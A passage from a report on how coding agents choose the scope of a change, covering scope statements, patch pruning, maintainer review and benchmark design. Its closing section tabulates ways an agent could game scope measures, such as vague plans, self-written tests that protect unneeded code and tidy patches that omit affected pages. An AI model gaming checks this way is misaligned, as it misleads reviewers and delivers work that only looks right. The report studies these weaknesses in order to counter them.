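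*TreeFlex* (2026) penalises individual out-of-scope steps. Its agent answers questions by searching documents, and it loses 0.2 for out-of-scope search steps even when it reaches the right answer. A coding agent could similarly lose points for an unauthorised edit on the way to a working patch, if someone had labelled which edits were authorised.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) gives agents points for steps such as exploring the code and running tests, and deducts points for long streaks of edits. Its method can reward either frequent testing or going straight from editing to submission, so a team could use different rules for different versions of a request. The paper's main contribution is this way of specifying rewards, and it calls its point values "relatively arbitrary".

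The no-change version of a task would be the easiest to produce. Gloaguen and colleagues' method only has to apply the developers' fix before the agent starts, so it works with any benchmark built like SWE-bench. Replacing that fix with a weaker model's failed one produces a matched task in which the agent still has work to do. Training on both versions could discourage an agent from assuming that any recent fix is a good one.

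None of these projects trains an agent on matched requests, where some versions call for a patch and others for a redesign. Such requests would take more work to produce because each version needs its own evidence and hidden tests. Some of this work could be automated. The KwaiKAT Team has already built over 100,000 project environments and rewrites the task descriptions from the merged changes. A similar system could write several sets of design notes for one change, but people who know the project would have to check that each set calls for the intended response.

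## Checking an agent's choice of scope

Even a well-trained agent will sometimes choose the wrong scope, so its team needs a way to notice. The mistake is easiest to fix before the agent edits anything, because correcting a plan takes a minute and backing out a merged redesign can take days.

### Before the first edit

Once an agent has reproduced the bug and read the relevant code, it can write down what it thinks the request covers. For the shop's returns page, the scope statement might be:

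```text
Request covers:     the date on the returns page
Cause:              the shared date function gives UTC dates
First step:         add an optional time-zone setting, used only by the returns page
Leaving alone:      the other five pages, all stored delivery times
Would change this:  a ticket or design note that wants local dates on other pages
```

The employee can see from the last line which missing fact matters most. If they know that customers have also complained about the tracking page, they can say so before the agent writes any code. If the agent finds such a complaint halfway through, it should revise the statement and show it to the employee again.

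The agent shouldn't write the statement too early, because a statement based on the complaint alone would probably leave out the invoices. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps in a request until it could explore the database.

Writing down the diagnosis next to the planned first step could also expose contradictions. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes edited the code even after recognising that somebody had already fixed the bug. A person or a simple program could stop an agent that reports no fault and then proposes a repair.

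These experiments tested parts of the procedure, but they didn't measure how often a person who reads a plan notices that its scope is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading a plan takes ten minutes, one proposed redesign in five is unwanted, and an unwanted redesign wastes ten hours. If the reader catches half of the unwanted redesigns, approval saves an average of one hour per plan, before subtracting the reading time. Approval saves time overall if the reader catches more than one in 12 of the unwanted redesigns.

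Plans for small patches don't warrant the same review. If one patch in 20 has the wrong scope and each mistake wastes three hours, a reader who caught every mistake would save an average of nine minutes per plan, which is less time than reading the plan takes. If every plan required approval, people would also learn to approve plans without reading them.

A team therefore needs a rule for which changes require approval, and line count is a poor one. It would be better to require approval for changes to stored data, to functions that other people's code relies on, and to anything that customers or the courier receive. A two-line correction inside the shop's date function would then need approval, while a 200-line test file would not.

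### Removing unneeded code afterwards

An agent can still add needless input checks while carrying out an approved plan. Goel and colleagues tried three ways of removing such extras from patches that had already solved their tasks in SWE-benchVerified. None used the benchmark's grading tests, because a team with a new bug wouldn't have them.

Stopping the agent when all of its own tests first passed would hardly have helped. The patches already contained most of the unneeded code by then, so their average share of needed blocks was 0.710, compared with 0.700 for the final patches.

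In a self-audit, the model had to justify every block of its diff and drop any it couldn't justify. In test-based pruning, a program reverted each block in turn and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

Precision and recall measure how well such a clean-up works. Precision is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the clean-up removed. Suppose an agent's patches contain 100 blocks of code, of which 12 are unneeded.

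| Clean-up (invented counts) | Blocks removed | Unneeded blocks among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Test-based pruning | 17 | 8 | 8/17 = 47% | 8/12 = 67% |

In this example, pruning finds twice as many unneeded blocks as the audit, but it also removes nine useful ones, compared with two for the audit. The real results were similar. Self-audits had 65.7% precision and 35.5% recall, while pruning had 46.3% precision and 67.3% recall. The comparison is rough because the audit covered 6,345 patches and pruning covered only the 2,495 that had suitable tests.

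After pruning, 89.1% of the patches still solved their task, so about one working patch in nine stopped working. The audit's removals broke 1.8% of the patches that the researchers retested. The 89.1% doesn't reflect all the damage from pruning, because a pruned patch can pass every test and still lack something the developer intended. A block counts as needed here if it has the same effect as the developer's patch, even when no test checks that effect, and most of the useful code that pruning removed was of this untested kind. Relying on the agent's own tests alone lowered precision further, to 39.6%.

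The audit seems the safer default for a patch that a colleague will review, because a reviewer is more likely to notice an unnecessary check than a missing one. The pruning program could still be useful if it only marked suspicious blocks for the reviewer to decide on.

Automatic pruning could also turn a wanted redesign back into a patch, as it could when cleaning training examples. An agent auditing itself could justify keeping its edits to the other five pages by citing an approved scope statement that covers all six.

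### Rewriting a patch

Some excess code can't be removed by deleting blocks. One patch handled four connection settings with four nearly identical conditions, and shortening it meant replacing them with a loop. Luo and colleagues trained a model to make this kind of revision. Their system, RECAP, takes another agent's finished patch, along with the bug report and the relevant code, and writes a more concise patch.

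Most of the 5,540 training examples paired a developer's short patch with a longer version written by another model. In some examples, the right answer was to return the patch unchanged. Training the model simply to reproduce the short patches made it cut too much, and the average number of tasks it solved across four repair systems fell from 293 to 276 out of 500. Luo and colleagues then trained it to prefer the developers' patches to its own attempts, and the average rose to 332.

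The table shows the combined results of testing three rules for when to use the shorter patch across the four systems, which had produced 1,300 correct patches in total.

| When the shorter patch replaces the original | Lines changed, compared with developers | Correct patches broken | Failed patches repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 242% more | – | – |
| Always | 4% more | 93 | 121 |
| When a judge model thinks it is safe | 10% more | 74 | 107 |
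| When it passes the tests | 19% more | 0 | 115 |

The last rule looks ideal because it used the same tests that graded the result. A team working on a new bug has weaker tests and should expect some breakage. Replacing every patch broke about 7% of the correct ones but repaired more than it broke. Some of those repairs may have come from giving a second model a try at the bug rather than from brevity.

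The four systems used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer agents leave less unneeded code in their patches, so a refiner would have less to remove. A refiner may also remove things that a team wants. For example, one trained to imitate developers' fixes could learn to delete an agent's new tests, because SWE-bench stores those fixes without their tests.

Tian and colleagues deal specifically with refactoring that an agent mixes into a repair. In their method, RefUntangle, a language model judges whether each refactoring is necessary for the repair and whether it is safe, meaning that it doesn't break other code. A model then revises the patch accordingly:

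| Judgement | Example in the shop | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safe | Making the time zone compulsory and updating all six pages | Keep |
| Necessary but unsafe | Making it compulsory but forgetting the warranty page | Fix |
| Unnecessary, safe or not | Renaming the date function for style | Remove |

The shop examples assume that the request covers all six pages. If it covers only the returns page, making the time zone compulsory is unnecessary, and RefUntangle should remove that change. The method therefore depends on how the judging model interprets the request.

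The two models that Tian and colleagues used as judges often differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 found something unnecessary or unsafe in 71% of the patches that contained refactoring, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.8% to 29.6% with DeepSeek as the judge, and from 18.9% to 47.0% with Gemini. Only 6 of 476 patches went on to solve their issue with DeepSeek, and 16 of 370 with Gemini.

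All of these patches had already failed to solve the issue, so the test can't measure how often RefUntangle would damage a working patch. A team that used the method on every change would care most about that risk.

### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can notice problems with scope that no test covers. In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were included to check whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

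The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the share of tasks for which maintainers would have merged their work. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

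It is hard to tell how many of these rejections were about scope. Maintainers could choose from three main reasons: the change didn't properly solve the problem, it touched unrelated code and broke it, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose. A patch that fixed only one symptom of a shared fault would probably fall under the first reason. Unrequested edits could fall under the second or third, depending on whether they broke anything. A future study could easily add "too narrow" and "too broad" to the list.

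The developers' fixes in the sample averaged about 17 changed lines, so the study includes few redesigns. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt, whereas a developer can usually revise a change after review. METR warns against treating the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

A rejected change can still be useful if it is quick to correct. In a review of 15 agent-written changes, METR (2025) estimated that those that passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average to make mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job. Estimating repair time would make sense for mistakes in scope too, since deleting an unwanted input check takes a minute, while fixing five forgotten pages could take an afternoon.

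### Scope in FrontierCode

The FrontierCode benchmark builds maintainers' judgement into its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for their own code and spent more than 40 hours on each. The requests are short, and the agent has to infer the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a real change from being merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

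A separate automatic check for scope can limit which files the agent may change, how many lines or files it may change, and where an edit may go, such as inside one function. Programs check the files and sizes, and a language model judges the location. A team could use a similar check in its daily work, taking the limits from the approved scope statement.

One FrontierCode task resembles the shop's redesign. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first lines would go to the new destination. A blocker caught this, but a test of the output would not have.

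Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) largely keeps this grading but adds more blockers and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those of version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers unstated requirements that an agent can infer. For example, if a bug report describes one path through the code and a neighbouring path has the same bug, the agent is expected to fix both.

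FrontierCode can therefore penalise an agent for changing too much or too little. An agent that rewrites unrelated files can fail the scope check, and one that fixes only the reported symptom can fail a thoroughness criterion.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in Cognition's own results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. These figures combine many criteria, so they don't show how often an agent chose the wrong scope. An agent can get zero for a task either by fixing the wrong set of pages or by making a programming error.

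The benchmark also gives a reason not to treat the developer's patch as the correct answer. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition writes that its audits often found subtle cases the original had missed. Goel and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used developers' patches as a standard, so some edits they counted as excess may have been improvements.

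### Testing the choice itself

A benchmark with one right answer per request can't show whether an agent chose its scope for the right reason. An agent that always looks for neighbouring bugs would meet many thoroughness criteria, even if it also changed the invoices when it shouldn't.

The matched requests proposed for training, which pair one complaint with four versions of the project, would work better as a test. An agent that always patches gets a quarter of the versions right but never a whole group of four. An agent that picks at random gets a whole group right once in 256. Researchers should therefore report the share of groups an agent gets entirely right, as well as the share of single versions. An agent that is right 80% of the time would get only about 41% of groups entirely right if its mistakes were independent.

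Training needs a single reward, but an evaluation can report the choice of scope and the quality of the code separately. Suppose two agents each produce 60 fully correct results in 100 tasks. One chose the right scope 90 times but made programming errors in 30 of those tasks. The other chose the right scope only 62 times but programmed nearly everything correctly. A team could help the first agent with better tests, but the second needs clearer requests or closer review of its plans.

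The evaluation could record the agent's choice by comparing the dates on all six pages before and after the change, using a parcel that arrived in Los Angeles in the evening. If only the returns page shows a new date, the agent chose the narrow scope, however it arranged the code. If four pages change, it probably chose the broad scope and missed the other two.

The tests also have to accept different ways of doing the same job. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. Such a test might reject a good redesign because the new function has a different name. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by having a language model adapt the tests to the names and other details an agent chose. This helps with open-ended tasks, but they then have to make sure the model doesn't also adapt a test to accept a wrong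 date.

To test cases where an agent should ask a question, an evaluation needs someone who can answer. Cognition's ideal is an agent that works from an informal request without repeated corrections or clarifications, and METR's maintainers saw only finished changes. An evaluation of scope could instead include a simulated employee who knows what customers have complained about but refers questions about invoices to the accountants. The agent would get credit for a question if the answer determines which pages to change, and lose credit if the project's documents already contain that answer.

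An evaluator still can't tell from the pages whether the agent corrected the shared function or pasted the conversion into all six. The evaluation therefore needs follow-up changes, which the agent must not see until it has submitted its work. A fresh agent could add a seventh page that uses the shared function. The new page should show the right date if the earlier agent corrected the function, and will probably show the wrong one if the earlier agent pasted the conversion into the old pages. Another follow-up could correct the shared function, which would expose any page that still had its own conversion, because its date would be converted twice.

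Some follow-ups should be unrelated to dates, and in others the shop should abandon the old pages. Otherwise, the evaluation would reward agents for preparing the code for every change they can imagine.

### How an agent could game each measure

An agent that learns how a team measures its choice of scope can score well without choosing well. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training or repeated prompting can favour whatever behaviour raises the score.

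| Measure | How to score well with a poor choice | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the approved plan | Write a plan so vague that any edit fits it | Require a list of pages, files and data |
| Size of the diff | Leave out tests, or fix one page when the request covers six | Test every page that the request covers |
| Share of blocks that tests need | Write tests that require the unneeded code | Check the new tests against the request |
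| Self-audit | Give a plausible reason for every block | Have somebody else check a sample |
| Approval by a maintainer | Submit a tidy patch and omit the other affected pages | Show the reviewer every caller of the function |
| Gaps found by asking | Ask about everything | Include requests that need no questions |
| Cost of later changes | Build in options for every possible change | Include later changes that don't use them |

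The more thoroughly an agent tests its own additions, the more necessary they appear. Suppose the agent makes the returns page show a blank when an order has no delivery time, which nobody requested, and adds a test that expects the blank. When the pruning program tries removing the new behaviour, the agent's test fails, so the program keeps the behaviour.

Combining measures helps because some of these tricks improve one measure but worsen another. Fixing only one page keeps the diff small but fails the tests for the other five. Building in extra options may make later changes easier, but it makes the diff larger. An agent could still find a weakness that all the measures share, such as not checking a rule about invoices that the evaluation's designers didn't know either.

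Lu and colleagues look for such weaknesses before they use a task. The task writer plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get an incomplete solution accepted, then writes a valid but unusual solution to check that the grading accepts it. Designers of a scope evaluation could submit the same responses to every version of the shop: the two-line patch, the six pasted conversions, the redesign, a question about invoices, and no change at all. The two-line patch should pass where only the returns page needs local dates and fail where every page does. If it gets the same score in both, the evaluation isn't measuring scope.
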